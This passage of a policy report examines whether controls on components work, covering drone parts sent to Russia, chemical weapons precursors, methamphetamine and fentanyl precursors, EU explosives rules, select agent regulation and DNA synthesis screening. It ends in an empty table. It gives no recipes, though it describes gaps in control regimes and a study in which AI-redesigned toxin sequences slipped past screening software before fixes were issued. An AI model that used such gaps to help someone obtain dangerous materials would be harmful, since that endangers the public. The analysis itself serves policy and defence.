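Some airports may have closed when no drone was present. Denmark's Aalborg airport closed for about an hour in November 2025, and investigators then found nothing (Gamereactor, *Denmark's Aalborg Airport temporarily closes over suspected drone threat*). Norwegian police dropped their inquiry into a closure of Oslo's airport for lack of evidence that drones had been there (UA.NEWS, *Flights were suspended at a German airport due to an unidentified drone*, 2025). Airports still have to take reported sightings seriously. In August 2026, security officials found a drone loaded with explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport, and federal police defused it.

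An "unidentified drone" may belong to a lost hobbyist or a saboteur, or may not exist, so it is impossible to say what share of the disruption is hostile. Fines and licences do little here because the authorities can't find the pilots to punish them.

Registration and Remote ID help indirectly against hostile users. Paul Everitt, who headed the British aerospace trade body ADS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that registration identifies legitimate users, which leaves the authorities with a smaller group to worry about. US Justice Department officials similarly told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI identify unregistered drones that could be in criminal use. But these measures only help police decide which drones to investigate. An unregistered drone may belong to someone who was merely careless, and a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID still has to be detected by other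 means and dealt with within minutes. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced $115 million for counter-drone work, according to AVweb's *FAA Tightens Drone Enforcement*.

### Western parts in attack drones

Keeping the parts from hostile users instead would be difficult. Arthur Holland Michel, who co-directed a drone research centre at Bard College, told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Domestic Threat of Drones* (2019) inquiry that anyone who wants a really dangerous drone needs either money or technical expertise. Determined groups can find both. Another witness, the geographer Anna Jackman, cited research showing that Islamic State had obtained consumer drones through 16 companies in seven countries.

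The war in Ukraine has been the biggest test of component control. Russia now builds its own version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to a set target and explodes on impact. The drone's airframe is simple, but its navigation and control units contain foreign chips. The United States had restricted trade with Iran for decades, and in February 2022 it and its allies imposed broad export controls on Russia. They later agreed on a list of about 50 categories of goods that Russia most needed for its weapons, including many ordinary electronic parts.

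Investigators can see how well component controls work by opening drones that crash or fail to explode. In 2022, Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones from Ukraine and found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. American companies made 82% of the parts. A brand name on a part doesn't prove that the company broke the law, because the part may have passed through several resellers or left the factory before the controls began. In October 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 549 drones and missiles from a single night's attack contained over 100,000 foreign-made parts. The exact total is doubtful, because Ukraine wants tighter controls and must have extrapolated from the weapons it recovered, but there is much less doubt that Russia can still get the parts.

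Trade data suggest the same. The KSE Institute in Kyiv and its partners estimated that Russia's imports of goods on the battlefield list in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level. By July 2025, Russia was launching more than 6,000 long-range drones a month.

Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid for restricted goods from China nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, while other buyers paid only slightly more. That is useful in a long war because it leaves Russia less money for other things. But the controls failed to make attack drones scarce. Many of the chips the drones use cost a few dollars, whereas the advanced AI chips that smugglers trade cost tens of thousands. Manufacturers sell these cheap chips in huge numbers for household and industrial goods, and when a Western part is hard to get, a Chinese one will often work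 instead.

### American limits on foreign drones

The United States has also restricted drones and parts in its own market, mainly to guard against spying and dependence on China. Chinese companies hold about 90% of the world market for commercial drones, according to the FAA, and most American manufacturers still rely on Chinese supply chains for batteries, motors, flight controllers and circuit boards.

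In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their critical components. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can keep selling models the FCC approved earlier, so a rule like this changes the fleet slowly, as old drones wear out. In January 2026, the FCC granted an exemption until the start of 2027 to products that the Pentagon had vetted and to those with enough American content.

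Imports had already fallen steeply by then. The United States imported 155,000 small drones in 2024, and the FAA gives two figures for 2025, 42,000 and 85,500. The FCC's decision came too late in the year to explain the fall. The FAA thinks that higher prices have driven away hobbyists, who are the most sensitive to cost, and slowed demand from professionals. If the new limits raise prices further, hobbyists will be affected first. Someone planning an attack may need only one drone and would probably still buy it at twice the price.

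## Can controls on ingredients keep dangerous chemicals out of reach?

Export controls could not keep cheap, replaceable chips out of Russian drones. Chemicals are a fairer test of component control. Nerve agents and synthetic drugs are made from particular ingredients, called precursors, and some of these are hard to replace. Each batch uses them up, so a producer has to keep buying more, which gives the authorities repeated chances to notice. But many precursors have legal uses in medicines, plastics or inks, so governments can rarely ban them outright and have to work out which buyers are lying about their purpose.

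### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not on the treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals governments have to report. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance, and its checks are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

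| Schedule | Chemicals | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, with almost no other use | One tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection; no transfers to non-members |
| 2 | Precursors and toxic chemicals with modest commercial uses | Declaration above set amounts; almost no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; exports to non-members need a certificate of end use |

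Members must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946. They must also declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals above the thresholds, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors visit declared sites to check the figures, including about 240 industrial plants in a normal year. The independent laboratories that analyse samples must pass regular proficiency tests to keep that role, according to WFUNA's *OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

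A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

The limits on transfers also give countries a reason to join. According to an account published by the WTO, the Convention's trade measures promote membership as well as prevent proliferation. This is plausible because a country outside the treaty can't easily buy Schedule 2 chemicals for its own industry.

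A separate arrangement, the Australia Group, coordinates export controls. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators learned that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree on a common list of precursors, equipment and some biological materials, and each requires licences under its own law to export them. If one member refuses a sale, the others consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so a buyer can't simply turn to another member.

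The Australia Group has no treaty and no inspectors, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. It also can't undo earlier sales. In 2014 the British government said that Syria had probably made nerve agents with chemicals that British firms exported in the 1980s.

### Stockpiles, Syria and Aum Shinrikyo

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of them, a rocket filled with sarin, 16 years after the original deadline. The result is still remarkable, because few treaties have eliminated an entire declared class of weapons. But the countries had agreed to give up these weapons, and inspectors could count only what governments showed them.

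Syria did not show inspectors everything it had. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017, sarin killed around 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Government forces also dropped chlorine, which is not on the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals and which cities need to treat their water. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it might have more than 100 sites to check.

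Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the main example of a private group making a nerve agent. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Thousands more needed treatment after the Tokyo attack. The sect had trained chemists, a purpose-built plant and plenty of money, and it bought its ingredients from ordinary suppliers. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no law against making sarin.

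Those ingredients would probably be harder to buy today. But the treaty's thresholds are meant to catch a state arming its military, and a terrorist group needs far less. Aum never produced the tonnes of sarin it had planned, and what it released in Tokyo was impure, so its lack of skill may have saved more lives than any control on ingredients did.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Chemical weapons programmes have been too rare for anyone to measure how many attacks the controls prevented. Illegal drugs provide much better evidence, because police and hospitals record their prices, purity and harm month by month.

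Methamphetamine is a stimulant that American producers made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. A US law extended record-keeping requirements to distributors of ephedrine tablets and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors that methamphetamine producers used nationwide.

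Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the closures as a natural experiment, comparing price, purity, hospital and arrest records from before and after. Methamphetamine use had been rising, so a sudden fall just after the closures would be hard to attribute to gradual changes in fashion or treatment. As a check, they looked at hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine. These did not change, so it is unlikely that hospitals had changed how they recorded drug cases.

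| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

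Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

This is strong evidence both that a control on ingredients can work and that producers can recover. But the case was unusual, because two companies were supplying half of an illegal market, and most governments will not find that. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, count the result among the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug availability in any developed country in 40 years.

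Producers recovered mainly by switching sources. Dobkin and colleagues describe how each federal law led producers to a source it did not cover. The 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law tightened the limits on other medicines but exempted those in blister packs. Congress lowered the limits again in 2000 and kept the exemption. In 2025, the DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* warned businesses that criminals were still looking for sources.

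### Cold medicines behind the counter

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain these ingredients. Most limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to keep the products behind the counter and ask for identification. Many also required shops to keep a logbook. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had just introduced limits with those that had not. They also accounted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes.

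The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36% and production within the United States by about a quarter. Yet the researchers found no rise in the price after adjusting for quality, and no significant change in arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Mississippi went further in 2010 and made the medicines available only on prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that this also reduced the number of small labs, but found no evidence that it affected the price.

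Part of the explanation is that small labs supplied little of the market. They made roughly 20% of the US methamphetamine supply in 2006, according to *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends in Small Toxic Lab Seizures* (McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2008). Large labs in the United States, Mexico and South-East Asia made the rest, and they didn't depend on local pharmacies for ingredients.

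Imports then replaced much of the lost production. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports an estimate by Freylejer and Orr that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. But buyers turned to Mexican methamphetamine, which reduced the effect on prices by 62% to 83%. Over the longer term, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to DEA figures cited in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*.

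The limits on cold medicines, then, did not make methamphetamine scarce, but they did more for safety. Home labs catch fire, contaminate the ground and expose children to toxic fumes, and police seized about 2,200 small labs in 2006, down from more than 10,000 in 2004. The decline benefited people living near the labs even if methamphetamine use did not fall, though people with colds had to queue at the counter for medicine.

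### Fentanyl and the next chemical on the list

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a counterfeit pill contains only about two milligrams of it, as the drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025). At that dose, one tonne makes 500 million pills. The illegal trade therefore needs very little precursor by the standards of the chemical industry, and its purchases are easy to miss.

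Chinese suppliers once shipped much of the finished fentanyl straight to North America. In May 2019 China put all fentanyl-like drugs under control. The trade then shifted to precursors, and Mexican criminal organisations made the drug, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. International rules covered the two main precursors, so suppliers began shipping uncontrolled alternatives. UN members brought three more chemicals under control in 2022 and another two in 2024. China restricted the first three in September 2024 and the other two in July 2025.

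Each addition to the list takes months or years, because officials must identify a chemical, agree that it matters and change the law in many countries. A supplier can change products much faster. Controlling a whole family of chemicals, as China did with fentanyl itself, avoids some of this delay but risks restricting legitimate products.

Given that history, few people expected a lasting shortage. US deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, but began falling in the middle of that year. By the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science, that a major disruption of supply helped cause the fall.

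The average purity of seized fentanyl powder peaked at well over 20% in mid-2023, according to DEA figures that Caulkins cited, and the agency's 2025 assessment found that purity declined through 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* says the same assessment reported signs that Mexican producers were struggling to get key precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them.

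Users noticed a change too. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, a 2025 conference paper, counted mentions of a "drought" on a Reddit forum about fentanyl. The word appeared in about 0.1% of threads between January 2020 and June 2023 (18 of 13,682) and about 3.6% between July 2023 and October 2024 (143 of 3,993). Reddit users are not typical drug users, and a word can catch on, but so many people would be unlikely to complain of a shortage if there was none.

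Canada has relied more than the United States on public-health measures, such as supervised sites for drug use, yet its overdose deaths began falling around the same time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. This counts against explanations that depend on American policy alone. Deaths could still have fallen in both countries because many of the people at highest risk had already died. Wider distribution of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, probably helped as well.

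The evidence for a fentanyl shortage is fairly good, but the evidence that Chinese controls caused it is weaker. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, connects the shortage to Chinese action that followed diplomacy with the Biden administration. But Presidents Biden and Xi made their agreement on fentanyl in November 2023, when deaths had already been falling for months, and China's new restrictions on precursors came later. Those measures may have prolonged the decline, but they can't have started it unless suppliers had become cautious in advance.

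The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects that the Science paper gives too little weight to the market's ability to adapt. The Partnership to End Addiction notes that the paper's researchers can't explain why traffickers haven't found new ingredients or suppliers, for example in India. *Study*, a University of Maryland announcement (Driscoll, 2026), reports that the researchers concede earlier shortages were brief. The current shortage has already lasted longer than experts expected, although producers still have other chemicals and methods they could use.

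### Explosives precursors in European shops

The ingredients of home-made explosives are even harder to control, because some are in products that ordinary people buy, such as fertilisers and cleaning agents. Since February 2021, the European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) has barred the public from buying certain chemicals above a set concentration. A country may issue licences for stronger products, up to a second limit, and buyers must show their licence on request. The public can't get a licence for anything above the second limit.

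Before granting a licence, the authorities consider why the applicant needs the product, whether a weaker one would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal record. Businesses can still buy the stronger products, but the seller has to ask about their trade and intended use. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

An earlier regulation, from 2013, let each country choose between a ban, licences and a register of sales. The European Commission found it "only partially effective", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018). The quantity of precursors on the market had fallen and the authorities were detecting more potential threats, but national systems differed too much and awareness of the rules varied along the supply chain. The 2019 regulation removed the option of a register, which recorded sales without requiring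 permission.

The European Commission lists terrorist attacks with home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. All came after the 2013 rules had taken effect, so the rules did not put the ingredients out of reach. Nobody can count how many would-be attackers gave up or were reported by a shopkeeper. The duty to report suspicious customers may well be more useful than the limits on sales, since a small purchase is enough for an attack and a report can give the police a lead.

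### When ingredient controls last

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 of the controls effective. Closing a dominant supplier worked in both cases they found. In one of them, the authorities shut a Mexican pharmaceutical company in 2007. Methamphetamine treatment admissions in Mexico then fell by 56%, and past-month use of the drug in the United States fell by 45%. Rules on wholesale trade worked in five of ten cases. Rules on retail sales worked in seven of 25, and some of those seven reduced only the number of labs. A few large suppliers are easier to watch than thousands of pharmacies, which is also why advanced AI chips look like a promising target for controls.

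Having few suppliers doesn't help much if producers can switch ingredients. Methamphetamine controls typically worked for between four months and two years, according to the review. A 1989 US law disrupted the heroin supply for two to five years. The longest effect followed a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to process cocaine. Several measures of cocaine use and harm then stayed low for at least seven years. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemical alternatives and can't easily move, because they depend on crops. The 2006 rule also closed off a substitute for a chemical that the United States already controlled.

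The cocaine result needs more testing. Other events may have affected the outcomes in seven of the 26 studies, and a single group of researchers produced much of the evidence on cocaine and heroin. Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking whether cocaine also became scarcer in other countries, since all of those countries get it from South America. If it didn't, something other than the controls probably caused the change in the American figures.

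Controls also work better when the illegal purchases are large enough to notice. An army that wants tonnes of nerve agent has to buy tonnes of precursor, and a plant that reports its stocks will struggle to explain the loss. A fentanyl producer or a bomb-maker needs much less. Record-keeping presumably helps, but the studies rarely separate its effect from that of a law's other provisions or measure how strictly it was enforced.

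The older successes may be hard to repeat. The most recent control in the review dates from 2010, and since then suppliers have begun designing chemicals to fall outside the lists. No control has held permanently. A temporary shortage of a drug that kills people every month is still well worth having, because many of those who would have died during it survive. A delay is less valuable against a group that needs to make a weapon only once, unless the police use the time to find the group.

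## Do controls on biological materials hold when DNA can be made to order?

Bacteria and viruses multiply, so someone with a small sample of a dangerous one may never need another, whereas a methamphetamine lab uses up its ingredients and has to buy more. Controls on pathogens therefore have to restrict access to the first sample. Until recently, nearly every sample came from another laboratory or from an infected person, animal or plant, and governments concentrated on the laboratories. Companies now make DNA to order from sequences that customers upload, which gives some pathogens another possible source.

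### Who may hold anthrax

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may hold, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. The program's list includes the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, the toxin ricin, the foot-and-mouth disease virus, and a bacterium that makes crops wilt. A shorter list, Tier 1, contains the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

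A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must tell the program which agents it will hold, who will have access, what work they will do and in which rooms. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew at least every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access and looks for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country. Each transfer needs advance approval, and only a registered laboratory may receive the material. A laboratory that wants to leave the program must prove that it has destroyed its stocks or passed them to another registered laboratory.

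The latest annual report covers 2024 and came out in September 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| People barred after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

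Officials oversee only 230 organisations, so they can carry out nearly one inspection a year for each, which no drone or car regulator could do. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. The paperwork may have put some laboratories off, and approval can be slow. One of the seven organisations that joined in 2024 had applied in 2019. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

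A loss means a laboratory could not account for an agent, perhaps because of a record-keeping error or a missing vial. The program reported all nine losses to the FBI. A release means that an agent got past the first physical barrier, such as a safety cabinet, or that a worker was exposed to it. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The program also says that since it began in 2003, work with listed agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public.

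That is a good safety record, but it covers only what is on the list. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died after infection with a weakened strain of plague that the rules exempted. The record also depends on laboratories recognising their own mistakes. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that staff believed they had killed, and that had reached nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody fell ill, but the approval system for transfers had not stopped the shipments, because the senders thought the rules no longer applied.

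The program also cannot make every listed agent scarce, since many of them occur in nature. In 2024, laboratories notified the program 1,484 times that they had identified a listed agent, often in a sample from a patient or an animal. Smallpox is the best example of a scarce agent. Vaccination eliminated it from nature by 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus.

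### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. Another 32,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

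If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he already had permission to handle anthrax and the skill to work with it. At the time, federal rules covered laboratories that sent or received listed agents, but not those that only held them. Congress then extended the rules to possession and added FBI checks of official records. Such checks are a weak defence against someone like Ivins, who had no criminal record and kept his job for years after they began. A panel of psychiatrists later concluded that his medical history should have kept him away from anthrax, and that nobody at the institute had followed it up. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

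Stock-keeping was poor too. In 2009 the institute suspended most of its work to count its collection and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. There was no sign of theft, but the institute could not have noticed the loss of a vial it had never recorded. Better records only partly solve this. Nuclear inspectors can check for losses by weighing a store, but weighing reveals much less about material that grows.

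### A sequence is information

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and the order of the bases is its sequence. A computer can store the sequence as text. Researchers have published the sequences of most of the listed pathogens because other researchers need them to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. No law could make that information scarce again.

The influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 had disappeared by the time scientists worked out its sequence from preserved tissue. In 2005, an American team used the sequence to rebuild the virus, and the American program now lists and regulates it as "Reconstructed 1918 Influenza virus". In 2002, another American team had made poliovirus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier.

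Both teams consisted of experts with well-equipped laboratories. Turning DNA into a pathogen takes skill that few people have, though researchers have begun to test whether AI can give novices some of that skill. Under American law, the select agent rules also cover genetic material that could produce a listed virus by itself, and making smallpox without authorisation is a serious crime. But the select agent program can register only the laboratories that come forward, and its staff have no way to see what customers order from DNA companies.

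Anyone who wants to use a DNA sequence has to turn it into a molecule, and most laboratories pay a supplier to do that. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls synthesis "a critical point of control" for this reason. Model weights also do nothing until someone runs them, but ordinary computers are widely available. DNA synthesis is still a specialist business.

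Synthetic DNA is no longer expensive. Suppliers price double-stranded DNA by the base pair, and in the early 2000s they charged roughly $4 for each. The price is now $0.07 to $0.09 in some cases, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a fall of about 98%. A gene 1,500 base pairs long would have cost about $6,000 then and costs $105 to $135 now. Cost was never a strong barrier for a well-funded group, but it did limit casual orders. The fall also makes screening more expensive relative to the order. An hour of a biologist's time was a small part of a $6,000 order, but it could easily use up the profit on a $120 one.

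### How suppliers screen orders

A careful supplier first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match rarely means bad intent, since vaccine developers need parts of dangerous viruses. The customer check helps staff tell a vaccine laboratory from a stranger with no reason to have the material.

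Many of the larger companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol based on US government guidance. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the business. RAND likewise says that the company pays for screening that benefits everyone. Gammack's firm would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on its rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

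Researchers who placed test orders found that suppliers comply unevenly with the voluntary standards. The 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work in this field, suggest how much remains to be done. The foundation wants more than 80% of suppliers and machine makers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

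It is hard to say how much 80% coverage would improve security. It would protect well against someone who picks a supplier on price or reputation, but less well against someone willing to search for one that doesn't screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that a system could work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically. There is no public record of an attack with a pathogen made from synthetic DNA, so nobody can estimate how many attacks, if any, screening has prevented.

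### The AI-designed proteins of 2025

Comparison with a database works well if the dangerous sequence resembles one already in it. A gene is the instruction for making a protein, and two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job. AI tools have become good at designing such variants, mostly for medicine and industry.

In a study led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether this would defeat the screening software. They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, into more than 70,000 variants, then ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The programs were good at catching the original proteins but often missed the redesigned ones, and some did much worse than others.

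The researchers privately told the software makers and government officials about the flaw before publishing, as security researchers do with flaws in computer programs. The makers had released fixes by the time the study appeared in Science in October 2025. With the fixes, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep their function.

The 97% is encouraging, but it measures detection of designs that a computer model predicted would work. Many of those might fail in a laboratory, because small changes can stop a protein from working, so the real danger could be much lower than the original failures suggest. The figure also describes one set of tools at one time, and AI has since moved from single proteins to whole genomes. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published 16 working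 viruses with AI-designed genomes, all of which infect only bacteria. Like antivirus software, screening software needs regular updates to keep up with new threats, and someone has to pay for them.

Checking orders against a longer list of known threats will not be enough. American officials had planned to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, regardless of what they resemble. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than finding a match, and a cautious program will flag more harmless orders, each of which takes someone time to check.

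### When the supplier is a machine

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. It saves researchers from waiting for a delivery and lets them keep their designs private, but no outside company handles the order. The manufacturer can check the customer once, at the sale. After that, any check on what the customer makes has to happen in the machine or in an online service it connects to.

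A supplier can keep DNA from a customer by refusing the order. When a synthesiser blocks a sequence, the customer still has the machine, so the control is only as strong as the machine's software, as it was with DJI's no-fly zones. However, regulators have only a few designs to test, because few companies make synthesisers.

The US health department recommends that manufacturers of synthesis machines build in a check on each sequence before synthesis and verify their customers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. A White House policy of November 2026 goes further for the laboratories it covers, requiring machines to refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The machines may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that a federal agency has verified.

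This applies to new machines, but Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries about the many already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require it, so the old machines will probably disappear only as they wear out.

### Voluntary, proposed and binding rules

This was the position in November 2026.

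| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Select agent rules | Binding | Anyone who holds a listed agent |
| United States | Health department screening guidance | Voluntary | Nobody |
| United States | National screening policy | Binding, in phases until October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
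| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Proposed | DNA suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | Binding | Sites that hold listed pathogens and toxins |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed | Suppliers of high-risk products and makers of benchtop machines |

A 2024 US framework would have required many federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they were screening. It was due to apply from 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within about three months. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

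The main change is that tests replace declarations. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and software itself, and the software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution, which gives universities a strong reason to police their own purchasing.

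The penalty works only on people who want federal money. Companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to screen. NIST's duties also depend on funding it may not get, and a future president could withdraw the whole policy.

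A law could reach every supplier. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, calls screening a "stopgap" until the government has a broader system. Members of both parties and the major American suppliers support the bill. Their support makes a law more likely, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

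The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act partly because national screening rules differ or do not exist. The Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. It still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* described it as a proposal in August 2026.

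Even if all of these proposals became law, they would leave out much of the industry. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which wants Washington and Beijing to discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins is more hopeful about market pressure, because foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers. That should work on large exporters, but small companies that sell mainly at home have less to lose. An agreement with China would therefore add coverage that American purchasing rules cannot provide.

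Screening is cheap compared with the harm it is meant to prevent, and would be worth making compulsory even if it stopped only the less capable attackers. But it can't protect against a trusted insider or a natural outbreak. Gronvall calls it one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of the disease.

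## What happened when governments tried to control things that can be copied as files?

A DNA sequence has no effect until a supplier or a machine turns it into a molecule, so governments can add a check at that step. Some files can be used with much less equipment. Encryption software runs on any computer, a gun design needs only a cheap 3D printer and some plastic, and a scanned banknote needs a colour printer. Governments have tried to control all three, with very different results.

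These are the answers to the five questions from the opening section. Gun kits, which contain parts for assembling a gun at home, have their own column because they are goods, not files.

| Question | Encryption software | Gun kits | Printed guns | Copied banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
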